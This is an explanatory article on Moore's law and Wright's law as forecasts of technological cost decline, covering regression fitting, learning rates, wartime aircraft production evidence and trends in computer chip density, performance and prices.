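# Moore's law, Wright's law and exponential fits as forecasts of technological improvement

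## The two laws and how an improvement rate is fitted

Technology forecasters estimate how cheap or capable a technology will be at some future date. They usually have a record, such as the price of a solar panel in each year since the 1970s, and want to predict its value in twenty years. Two formulas dominate quantitative forecasting. Moore's law, in its general form, is the hypothesis that a technology's cost or performance changes by a constant percentage per year. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made a narrower claim in 1965 about the number of components on a chip, which others later generalised. Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost is a power law of cumulative production, so cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 based on aircraft costs.

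Technologies improve at very different rates, and some do not improve at all. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared three sources of electricity. After inflation, coal cost about the same as in 1890, while nuclear power in the United States had become two or three times more expensive since the 1950s. The price of a watt of solar capacity had dropped from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A sceptic can fairly ask why the next twenty years should resemble the last, since coal prices might plunge and solar prices might rise again. Answering that question first requires estimating a rate of improvement from past data, and the two laws define that rate differently.

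### The formulas and their straight lines

Let c be the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t the time in years and z cumulative production, the total number of units made up to that time. Moore's law is then

c(t) = c₀·exp(−μt)

where c₀ is the cost at the start and μ is the annual improvement rate. Wright's law is

c = A·z^(−b)

where A is the cost of the first unit and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls as production accumulates. Both formulas also work for performance, with the signs of the exponents reversed.

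Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that Moore's law forecasts cost at a given date, while Wright's law forecasts it at a given level of cumulative production. To get a cost for 2046 from Wright's law, a forecaster must first forecast how much the industry will have made by then.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) suggests separate terms for the data and the hypothesis. An experience curve is any plot of cost against cumulative production, and Wright's law is the hypothesis that this curve follows a power law. Forecasters also use other shapes. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists S-curves, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off, alongside exponential laws and experience curves. Neither Moore's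 law nor Wright's law includes any levelling off, so both allow cost to keep falling towards zero indefinitely.

Taking logarithms turns each law into a straight line:

log c = log c₀ − μt

log c = log A − b·log z

A plot for Moore's law has an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic cost axis. Equal distances on the cost axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 1. If the law holds, the points fall along a line of slope −μ. A plot for Wright's law uses logarithmic scales on both axes, and the line has slope −b. On ordinary axes, both curves drop steeply and then flatten out near the bottom of the chart, where a cost of 2 is hard to distinguish from a cost of 1, even though it is twice as high.

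The logarithms here are natural. The choice of base does not affect b, because it rescales both axes equally, but it does affect μ. A slope read off a base-10 plot against time must be multiplied by 2.303.

### Percentages, doubling times and learning rates

A constant μ corresponds to a yearly fall in cost of 1 − exp(−μ). This fall is close to μ itself for slowly improving technologies, so μ = 0.02 means a fall of 2.0% a year, but the gap widens as μ grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports μ = 0.446 for DRAM, a type of computer memory, which is a yearly fall of 36%.

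A cost that falls at rate μ halves in ln 2/μ years, or about 0.693/μ, and a quantity that grows at rate μ doubles in the same time. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years and a cost that halves every two years both have μ = 0.347, but the quantity rises 41% a year while the cost falls 29%. Percentages for rising performance and falling cost are therefore comparable only after both are converted to μ.

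For Wright's law the usual summary is the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls when cumulative production doubles. Doubling z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.322, each doubling reduces cost to 2^(−0.322) = 0.80 of what it was, a learning rate of 20%. Some authors instead report the 0.80, commonly called the progress ratio, a term used in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). A reader who mistakes a progress ratio of 80% for a learning rate of 80% will get a forecast that is far too optimistic.

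The conversion trips up careful people too. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives two endpoints for solar panels: $106.09 a watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.377 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553. Capacity doubled 20.9 times between those dates while the price fell by a factor of 281, so each doubling divided the price by 1.31. That leaves 76.3% of the price per doubling, a learning rate of 23.7%. The article's footnote has 19.3%, because it puts the 0.31 into the formula as though it were b. The correct b is 0.39. (The 20% in the article's main text is an average over many published studies, and the slip does not affect it.)

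### Fitting the line

Calculating the rate from two endpoints ignores the data between them, and an unusual price in either year distorts the result. The standard remedy is to fit a least-squares line to the logged data, which is the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Squaring keeps points above and below the line from cancelling, and it penalises one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

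If y is log cost, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the times and the log costs, the slope is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

and the line passes through the point (t̄, ȳ). For Moore's law μ is minus this slope. For Wright's law, put log z in place of t and the result is −b.

Suppose a product costs 100, 90, 84, 74 and 67 in five successive years. The formula gives μ = 0.0997, a fall of 9.5% a year, and the fitted line reaches a cost of about 9 twenty years after the last observation. If progress had stalled in the fifth year and the cost had stayed at 74, the estimate would drop to 0.080, or 7.7% a year, and the twenty-year forecast would rise to more than 14. Points at the ends of the record affect the slope most because they lie farthest from t̄, and a long extrapolation magnifies their effect. The forecast's starting point also depends on the model. A trend-line forecast continues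 from the fitted line, even when the latest cost lies well off it, whereas a random walk with drift, a model in which each year's shock persists, starts from the latest cost.

Wright's law also requires cumulative production since the first unit, but statistics rarely go back that far. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing production by assuming that output had always grown at its average recorded rate. Cumulative production before the first recorded year then equals that year's output divided by the growth rate, so at 5% growth it is twenty times that year's output. For a slow-growing product, this estimate makes up most of the total, and the learning rate can be very strange. Their exponent for neoprene rubber is 1.447, which implies a learning rate of 63% per doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production grew by only about 1.5% a year. At that rate it doubles every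 46 years, so the 13-year record does not include a doubling.

### What a high R² is worth

Published fits usually include an R², the share of the variation in the logged data that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line. A high R² shows that cost's departures from a constant rate of change were small compared with its total change over the period.

R² depends on how steep the trend is, as well as on how widely the data scatter around it. If two technologies each have twenty years of data that scatter around the trend by about 10%, the one improving at μ = 0.10 will have an R² of around 0.97, and the one improving at μ = 0.01 will have an R² of around 0.25. The Duke University notes *Linear regression models* say that there is no absolute standard for a good R² value.

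R² also doesn't measure how well a fit will hold outside the fitted period. Suppose performance follows an S-curve that grows at a rate of 0.5 a year early on and reaches half its ceiling in year 20. An exponential fitted to years 0 to 10 will have an R² above 0.999, and the data from those years will show no sign of the later slowdown, but the forecast for year 30 will be nearly 150 times too high.

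Extra flexibility makes the forecasts worse. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines the two laws by letting cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from the main comparison. When two explanatory variables rise together, as time and cumulative production do, a regression can split the effect between them in many ways that fit the past equally well but give different forecasts.

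Cost and production may also correlate only because both follow trends. Any two series that drift steadily will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Lafond and colleagues checked for this with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is low when each year's error tends to resemble the previous year's. A Durbin–Watson statistic below R² is a traditional warning sign of a spurious regression, and they found this in about half of their 51 products and technologies. This does not prove that the experience curves are spurious, but it is a good reason not to rely on R² as evidence for them.

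A hindcast is a better test. The forecaster fits the line to only the early part of the record, extends it, and compares the result with the later data, noting how the error grows with the forecast horizon, the number of years ahead. Hindcasts can also mislead if the future breaks with every pattern in the record, but they at least test how accurately the method forecasts.

### Sahal's equivalence

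Under Moore's law, cost falls over time regardless of how much is produced. People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, in which producers find improvements as they make things and cumulative production stands in for their experience. Decades of data have mostly not settled which law is right, for a reason that Sahal gave in 1979.

Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that z = z₀·exp(gt). Put this into Wright's law:

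c = A·[z₀·exp(gt)]^(−b) = A·z₀^(−b)·exp(−bgt)

The factor A·z₀^(−b) is a constant, namely the cost at time zero. Call it c₀ and the result is Moore's law, c = c₀·exp(−μt), with

μ = bg

Any technology that obeys Wright's law also obeys Moore's law if its cumulative production z grows exponentially. Conversely, if cost falls exponentially with time at rate μ while z grows exponentially at rate g, then cost plotted against z follows an exact power law with b = μ/g, even if cost depends only on time.

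For example, suppose b = 0.322, the 20% learning rate from above, and g = 0.30, so cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years. Then μ = 0.322 × 0.30 = 0.097, which means cost falls 9.2% a year and halves about every seven years.

Real data come close to this. The table uses estimates from Lafond and colleagues, who measured b, g and μ separately for each technology.

| Technology | b | g | b × g | μ, measured directly |
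|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoprene rubber | 1.447 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Solar panels | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 0.824 | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

Laser diodes and wind turbines fit worst, and they are the two technologies in the table whose cumulative production grew most erratically. The gap is roughly what we would expect if cost had fallen at a rate that didn't depend on booms and lulls in production, which would count against Wright's law. But with 12 and 19 years of noisy data, it could easily be due to chance.

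Growth in z is rarely erratic, because one bad year for sales barely changes a total that has built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation in which the variance of growth in cumulative production equals the variance of growth in annual production times tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At g = 0.30, growth in cumulative production fluctuates only about 39% as much as growth in annual production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a fairly steady rate, and a regression cannot easily separate its effect from that of time. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that a cost that falls steadily with each doubling of output is weak evidence for learning by doing, because the plot would look about the same whether learning caused all of the progress or none of it.

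### Where the forecasts part

The two laws give the same forecast only while cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate. In the worked case, b = 0.322 and the past growth rate is 0.30. If cumulative production grows at half that rate, 0.15, for the next twenty years, Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall at μ = 0.097, leaving exp(−1.93), or 14%, of the original cost. Under Wright's law, the improvement rate halves along with g, cumulative production doubles 4.3 times instead of 8.7, and 38% of the original cost is left. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6, even though both laws fit the same past data equally well.

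The two laws give different forecasts for solar power if growth in deployment slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind deployment kept growing at current rates, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. They consider this difference small compared with the general uncertainty of the forecasts, and regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

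The difference matters more for policy than those figures suggest. If production drives cost down, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by subsidising its early, expensive units. If cost falls over time for other reasons, such as research elsewhere in the economy, the same subsidy pays for expensive units but does little to make later ones cheaper. Causation may also run the other way, with falling prices attracting buyers and so raising production. The first thing to settle about any fitted rate is therefore which variable drives improvement, and that requires a case in which production did not grow steadily over time.

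A forecaster also has to know which producers a fitted rate describes. Imagine two producers with equal output and equal costs, one of which cuts its cost by 15% a year and the other by 5%. Their average cost falls by 10% in the first year. Extending that pooled rate, estimated from both producers together, for twenty years gives a forecast of 12% of the original cost. But the fast producer will be at 4%, the slow one at 36% and their average at 20%, so the pooled rate is wrong for all three. Separate rates for each group would have got all three right, but dividing a short record among several groups leaves fewer points for each estimate.

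The same problem can arise when a single product changes. McNerney and colleagues give the example of Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well for the two decades Ford made it. Ford then turned to better cars that cost more. The fitted rate applied to one design with a fixed standard of performance, so it could not be used to forecast the price of Ford's next car.

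## Aircraft from 1936 to 1945: does production or time lower cost?

Aircraft manufacturing supplied the first data for Wright's law. During the Second World War, aircraft output rose so fast and then fell so abruptly that it did not follow a smooth trend. This gives a rare chance to separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of time.

### What Wright measured

Theodore Wright published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936, when he was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) reports that he had been studying how cost varied with quantity since 1922. The mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane seem to have inspired him, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*.

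Wright's main formula concerned labour. If Y is the average number of direct labour hours per aircraft over the first X aircraft, then

Y = a·X^(−b)

where a is the number of hours the first aircraft took. Each doubling of X reduced the average by about 20%. Forecasters now usually apply the law to the latest unit instead of the average of all units so far. Total hours for X aircraft are X·Y = a·X^(1−b), and differentiating gives roughly (1 − b)·a·X^(−b) hours for the Xth aircraft. Both versions therefore have the same learning rate once X is large, but with b = 0.322 the latest aircraft takes only 68% as many hours as the average. A planner who mistakes the average for the latest unit will overestimate the hours for the next aircraft by nearly half.

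Wright also plotted the components of cost separately and found that materials and overhead became cheaper per aircraft too. He assumed that the manufacturer made no major design changes. On logarithmic axes, the slope of his total cost curve changed at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft. Mishina notes that Wright's data covered fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in the other, so the last two changes of slope lay far beyond the data.

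He gave several reasons for the decline. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes interrupt them. The manufacturer spreads the time spent setting up machines over more aircraft, and better tooling and standardisation allow it to hire less-skilled workers. Only the workers' growing proficiency is clearly learning by doing. The saving on set-up time depends on the size of the order, so a factory with an order for 500 identical aircraft would benefit even if it had never built one before.

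Mishina points out that these reasons closely match Adam Smith's 1776 explanation of why a pin factory with divided labour makes so many pins per worker. Smith attributed the gain to the scale of operations, meaning output per day, whereas in Wright's law it depends on total output to date. Wright may not have intended to choose between these explanations. He labelled his horizontal axis N, for the aircraft's place in the sequence, and manufacturers at the time built so few aircraft that a monthly rate of output would have been impractical to measure.

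### Forecasts for wartime factories

The war produced much longer records. American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in a history of the Army Air Forces. Armen Alchian, an economist working for the RAND Corporation, used wartime data to test how well fitted curves forecast labour hours. In 1948, RAND needed cost estimates for alternative weapon systems. Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, recalls that the data exposed the potentially embarrassing error of relating cost to the rate of output and ignoring how many units a plant had already built. He finished the paper by 1949, but military secrecy delayed its publication until 1963.

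Alchian's forecast errors were large. According to Colasuonno's summary, average curves for the whole industry or for a general type, such as bombers or fighters, gave a weighted average error of 25% for the first 1,000 aircraft. Curves fitted to a particular manufacturer's own past performance gave errors of 22%. Fitting each manufacturer separately therefore helped only slightly, probably because each one's record was short and noisy. Alchian found no sign that hours had stopped falling, though he could not rule out that they would level off at much larger outputs.

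His contemporaries disagreed about how much the slopes varied. A. B. Berghell compared four aircraft and found no significant difference between their slopes, but K. A. Middleton found that slopes differed, and Colasuonno could find no other author who agreed with Berghell. The curves also differed in height. Crawford and Strauss found that bombers needed fewer hours per pound than fighters or transports. They attributed this to the bombers' high priority and to their size, which gave workers better access during assembly. Fighters were more complex and had more design changes.

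Fox and colleagues warned in 2008 that projections of labour hours can fail even when a single facility builds an almost identical product in large lots, without design changes or breaks in production (cited in Johnstone, 2022, *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*).

The B-17 bomber shows how a forecast from Wright's law can go wrong. Mishina studied Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, where the five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe, excluding engines and armament. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. A regression on cumulative output gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%, with an R² of 0.92. But monthly deliveries had peaked at 362 in March 1944, after which Boeing began converting the plant to build the larger B-29. The 100 aircraft delivered in December took an average of 21,357 hours each, 39% more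 than in August. Wright's law cannot produce such a rise, because cumulative production never falls.

Labour hours also fell much further than cost. The price the government paid Boeing for a B-17 fell by 40%, from $242,200 for the first of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last, while labour hours fell by as much as 89%. Mishina explains that materials made up most of an aircraft's cost. A learning rate estimated from labour hours is therefore a poor guide to the future price of an aircraft.

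### How a regression overstates learning

An experience curve may forecast costs well even if production isn't what lowers them. Nordhaus (2014) raised this problem in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* because economists had begun to put experience curves into models of energy and climate policy. In these models, building more of a technology makes it cheaper, so the results depend on whether production causes the decline in cost.

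Suppose that experience lowers cost with exponent b, and that outside progress, such as better machine tools from another industry, lowers it at a rate h a year however much of the product anyone makes. Then

c = A·z^(−b)·exp(−ht)

If cumulative production z grows at a steady rate g, log cost falls by bg + h each year while log z rises by g. A regression of log cost on log z alone returns the ratio of the two:

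fitted exponent = (bg + h)/g = b + h/g

If h = 0.05, b = 0.15 and g = 0.30, the true learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.15), or about 10%. The fitted exponent is 0.15 + 0.05/0.30 = 0.317, which gives a learning rate of about 20%, twice the true value, even though the regression fits the data perfectly (R² = 1).

The bias is worst for products whose output grows slowly, because h/g is then large. With the same h and b but g = 0.05, the fitted exponent is 1.15 and the apparent learning rate is 55%. Neoprene rubber's implausible learning rate of 63% may be an example, since outside progress alone would have produced an exponent of 1.4.

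When production grows steadily, adding time to the regression can't separate the effects of production and time, because of Sahal's equivalence. Any values of b and h that satisfy bg + h = 0.095 fit equally well, from b = 0.317 with no outside progress (h = 0) to b = 0 with h = 0.095.

Causation can also run from cost to production. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, so that a 1% fall in price raises annual purchases by about ε%, and let d be the rate at which purchases would grow if the price stayed constant. If price equals cost and growth is steady, Nordhaus's model gives

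fitted exponent = (h + bd)/(d + εh)

Suppose there is no learning, so b = 0, and no growth in demand apart from the response to price, so d = 0. The fitted exponent is then 1/ε. With ε = 3 and outside progress of 0.05 a year, production grows at 0.15 a year only because the product is getting cheaper. The regression gives an exponent of 0.333, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%. A government that bought extra units because of this result would not reduce the cost.

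If buyers ignore price, ε is zero and the formula reduces to b + h/d, which still overestimates b. Removing reverse causation is therefore not enough to identify b. A convincing test also requires production to grow unevenly.

### The war as a natural experiment

American military production came close to meeting both conditions, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940 the authorities had listed price among twelve criteria for placing contracts, but by March 1942 they used only three, with speed of delivery first and price absent.

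Orders then levelled off and fell as the war turned. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle still kept falling, roughly in line with Wright's law. This differs from what happened to the B-17 and is evidence against the monthly rate of output as the cause. It helps less in separating the effect of cumulative production from that of time, since both continued to increase.

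Data on a single vehicle cannot show whether production or time lowers cost, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, mostly at individual plants, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives. The second has total unit costs for 523 military products, from bombers to clothing, each at an early and a late date. Those costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

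Their preferred regression relates changes to changes:

Δlog c = −h − b·Δlog z + error

Δ is the change from one month to the next. The constant h measures how much log cost falls in a month when cumulative production barely grows, and b measures the additional fall when cumulative production grows quickly. For products with only two cost figures, they used the change between the two dates and the number of months between them. In each dataset, they estimated a single b and a single h by pooling all products.

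The wartime records for individual products omit output from before the war. In the *Online Appendix* to their article, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) put aircraft production at 62,401 before the war and 296,429 during it, so they assumed that each model began with experience equal to 21% of its wartime output. For trucks, the prewar total was about twice the wartime one. These assumptions affect the result because the larger a product's prewar total, the smaller the proportion by which its cumulative output grows during the war. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not apply this correction to their main estimates for labour hours, because it would have assigned the least prior experience to late-starting plants, which could learn most from others.

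### Experience and time each account for about half

The table gives their main estimates, with learning rates calculated from b. The changes in cost and cumulative production are average monthly changes in the logarithm, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Fall in cost | Growth in cumulative production | b | Learning rate | h, × 100 | Share of fall due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6 | 20.1 | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2 | 33% |
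| Unit costs of products | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4 | 54% |

In the first row, growth in cumulative production contributes 0.217 × 20.1 = 4.4 of the monthly fall of 6.6, and the time trend contributes the other 2.2. Averaged over the datasets, the two contribute about equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that outside progress and production experience both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

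The second dataset also shows Nordhaus's bias. The regression gave an exponent of 0.098 without a time trend, nearly twice the 0.055 it gave with one. His formula predicts that the exponent without the trend would be 0.055 + 0.004/0.074, or about 0.11. The actual bias is a little smaller, as expected, because production did not grow at a steady rate.

The even split is less secure than the table suggests because it depends on the choice of regression. When Lafond and colleagues fitted the levels of labour hours instead of the monthly changes, b rose to 0.304 and the time trend dropped to 0.004 a month, which reduced the share of the total fall due to time from 33% to about 6%. They have good reason to prefer the regression on changes, since errors in the levels persist from month to month. The fit gives little help in choosing between explanations, because R² in the regression on levels was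 0.75 with or without the time trend.

The contract prices provide the weakest evidence. When the regression on changes included both time and experience, neither had a statistically significant effect. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared. They had also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose. Different assumptions about prewar production often increase the share of the decline due to time, though Lafond and colleagues judge that this share could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

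Time and experience were hard to separate even in wartime. The correlation between time and the logarithm of cumulative production was 0.81 for the labour data and 0.86 for the contract prices, but only 0.59 for the unit costs. Earlier work on the chemical industry had found correlations above 0.90. The lower wartime correlations made estimates of b more stable. In separate regressions for 118 of the labour series, adding a time trend usually changed b only modestly, whereas in Nordhaus's peacetime data doing so could change it more than tenfold.

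Wartime contracting also weakens the experiment. The government renegotiated contracts to match the costs that firms could demonstrate, so suppliers had little direct reason to cut costs, though efficient ones could hope for further orders. Officials frequently used Wright's law when negotiating aircraft prices, and Wright himself ran American aircraft production during the war. Some contract prices may therefore have followed an experience curve partly because the negotiators expected them to. Labour hours do not have this problem, but they can fall because a plant buys more machinery. Peter Thompson studied the wartime Liberty cargo ships and found that much of the apparent learning came from additional capital.

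Neither cumulative production nor the time trend shows why costs fell. Production may reflect workers' practice or research that grew with output, and the time trend covers everything that improved all products at the same rate. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, and omitting it may have inflated both estimates. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs, so the results are harder to apply to products that manufacturers continually redesign, such as solar panels.

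Individual products also differed widely from the pooled b. In the individual regressions, the cost of some products fell steeply as experience accumulated, while the cost of others hardly fell. Rates of improvement varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered. Some of the variation is noise from short series, as in Alchian's forecasts, but a government that subsidises one product still cannot safely assume that it will improve at the average rate.

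### The same forecast, different advice on subsidies

The wartime evidence supports subsidising production in some cases. Lafond and colleagues conclude that extra demand will lower a product's cost if the product's history shows a link between experience and cost. They say governments should also support the wider innovation system, because much of the improvement came from outside the product's own production.

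Doubling cumulative production lowered the cost of the 523 products by only about 4%, and the time trend alone lowered it by as much in under ten months. Unlike a government in 1942, a peacetime government can often wait for costs to fall instead of producing more, provided that outside progress continues at a similar rate.

In the worked case with h = 0.05, b = 0.15 and g = 0.30, Wright's law with the fitted exponent of 0.317 and Moore's law with μ = 0.095 give the same forecast while production grows steadily. Suppose a government considers a programme that would double cumulative production by a certain date. The fitted version of Wright's law predicts that cost on that date would be 20% lower than without the programme, and Moore's law predicts no reduction. The true reduction would be 10%. If buyers would otherwise spend $10 billion on the product over the following year, they would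 save $1 billion on the same purchases, compared with a forecast of $2 billion from the fitted version of Wright's law and nothing from Moore's law. Counting only that year's savings, a programme that cost $1.5 billion would lose $500 million, although the fitted version of Wright's law would predict a profit of $500 million.

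## Computer chips since 1965: one law, several growth rates

Computer chips, the subject of Gordon Moore's original forecast, are the best-known example of a technology that improved steadily for decades. Their fitted rate of improvement depends heavily on what the forecaster measures. For example, transistors kept shrinking for a decade after clock speeds stalled.

### Five points and a ten-year forecast

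In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components, such as transistors and resistors, it made economic sense to put on one chip. He was then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. Components on the same chip share the silicon and the packaging, so adding more makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that too many chips come out faulty. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which Moore put at 50 in 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason it would not keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

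According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, so he was forecasting about twice as far ahead as his record went back. His figure of 65,000 components for 1975 seems to come from that line and not from the latest chips. A line that starts from a single transistor in 1959 and doubles every year reaches 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, which would turn 50 components into 51,200. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) puts the number that fitted on a laboratory chip at about 60, which would become about 61,000.

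### Why Moore changed the rate in 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that complexity had indeed approximately doubled every year. (He was now counting components on the most complex chips available, rather than on those with the cheapest components.) Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Because the factors multiply, their annual improvement rates add up:

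| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Annual improvement rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 0.187 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32 | 0.217 | 3.2 years |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 0.288 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000 | 0.693 | 1 year |

Cleverness mostly meant filling the chip with components instead of wiring and the gaps that isolate components. It had contributed the most, but the newest memory chips wasted so little space that Moore thought better layouts could fit at most four times as many components. He expected the other two trends to continue, and concluded that the doubling time might lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

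Without the contribution from cleverness, Moore's remaining rates add up to 0.404 per year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, which is slightly faster than he forecast. From the mid-1970s, memory chips quadrupled their capacity every three years, or doubled it every 18 months. Moore's three factors therefore gave a better forecast for memory than the round number he drew from them.

Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components on a chip by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by 102, and doubling every two years by 32. The count would grow from 65,000 in 1975 to 67 million in 1985 at Moore's old rate of doubling every year, but to 2.1 million at his new rate of doubling every two years.

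### Density, speed, energy and cost

Each new generation of chip manufacturing has traditionally shrunk the smallest feature on a chip by 30% in length and width, which halves its area and doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given space. The table's figures for density, clock speed and performance come from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, and those for cost and price come from Flamm (2021), *Measuring Moore's Law*. The table also gives each rate as μ, for comparison.

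| Measure | Period | Yearly change | μ | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, from feature size | 1971–1994 | +27% | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| | 1994–2014 | +44% | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Clock speed of new Intel desktop chips | early 2000s to early 2010s | +2.5% | 0.025 | 28 |
| Performance on standard tests | 1990–2000 | +60% | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| | 2000–2004 | +41% | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| | 2004–2013 | +29% | 0.25 | 2.7 |
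| Intel's cost per transistor | 1995–1999 | −21% | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| | 1999–2007 | −31% | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| | 2007–2012 | −18% | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Processor prices, official US index | 1995–1999 | −50% | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| | 2007–2011 | −11% | 0.11 | 6.1 |
| | 2011–2015 | −3% | 0.03 | 23 |

Transistor density began growing faster in the mid-1990s, not long before performance growth slowed. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, had linked the two. Smaller transistors switch faster, so until about 2004 each new generation of chips ran existing software faster without any effort from programmers. Then chips began to produce more heat than cheap cooling systems could remove, and Intel's fastest chips stayed at around 4 gigahertz for years.

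The same shrinking had also improved energy efficiency. In theory, a 30% reduction in length cut the time a transistor took to switch by 30% and halved its power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so each switch needed 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 times as much energy as a generation earlier. With a new generation every two years, efficiency would double every 1.3 years. But in the mid-2000s, power stopped falling in step with size. Researchers later projected that by 2018 as many as half of a chip's processing cores might have to stay switched off at any time to prevent overheating.

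Chip makers responded by putting several cores on each chip. How much this helps depends on the software. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/n)

With p = 0.9, four cores make the program 3.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The 29% in the table comes from tests that run several tasks at once and so measure the combined performance of all the chip's cores. For single tasks in non-scientific computing, Flamm found that performance grew only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

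Cost per transistor is harder to establish because few companies publish it. The figures in the table come from a 2012 Intel presentation to investors, which shows the decline in cost slowing after 2007. In 2015 Intel presented a different history without that slowdown, in which cost had fallen by only 12% to 18% a year between 2001 and 2012 and was now falling faster. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from counting the transistors on real chips to a theoretical measure of density.

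Other companies' costs followed a different trend. From about 2012, firms that design chips and pay someone else to make them complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper. One reason was the cost of the masks used to project a design onto silicon. A set cost at most $700,000 in 2001 and at least $10 million for the generation Intel introduced in 2014. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but a small designer could not. As late as 2022, the heads of Nvidia, which designs chips, and Intel, which also makes them, disagreed about whether Moore's law was dead.

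### The dispute over processor prices

Buyers care most about price-performance, or how much computing a given sum buys. Here the choice of method matters even more than the choice of measure. For 2009 to 2013, the official index shows processor prices falling by 6% a year, while the index that Byrne and colleagues prefer shows them falling by 42% a year. Computing power that cost $100 in 2009 would cost $78 in 2013 by the first index and $11 by the second.

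The official index is a matched-model index, which compares the price of a processor with the price of the same processor a few months earlier. This works if makers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive. Around 2000, Intel cut the list price of every new desktop processor within a year, but it did so for only about 20% of the models introduced from 2010 to 2012. When list prices stay fixed, the index hardly changes, even if each new model offers much more for the same money.

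The alternative is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate price from quality. Byrne and colleagues took two adjacent years at a time and fitted

log P = α + β·log S + δ·D + error

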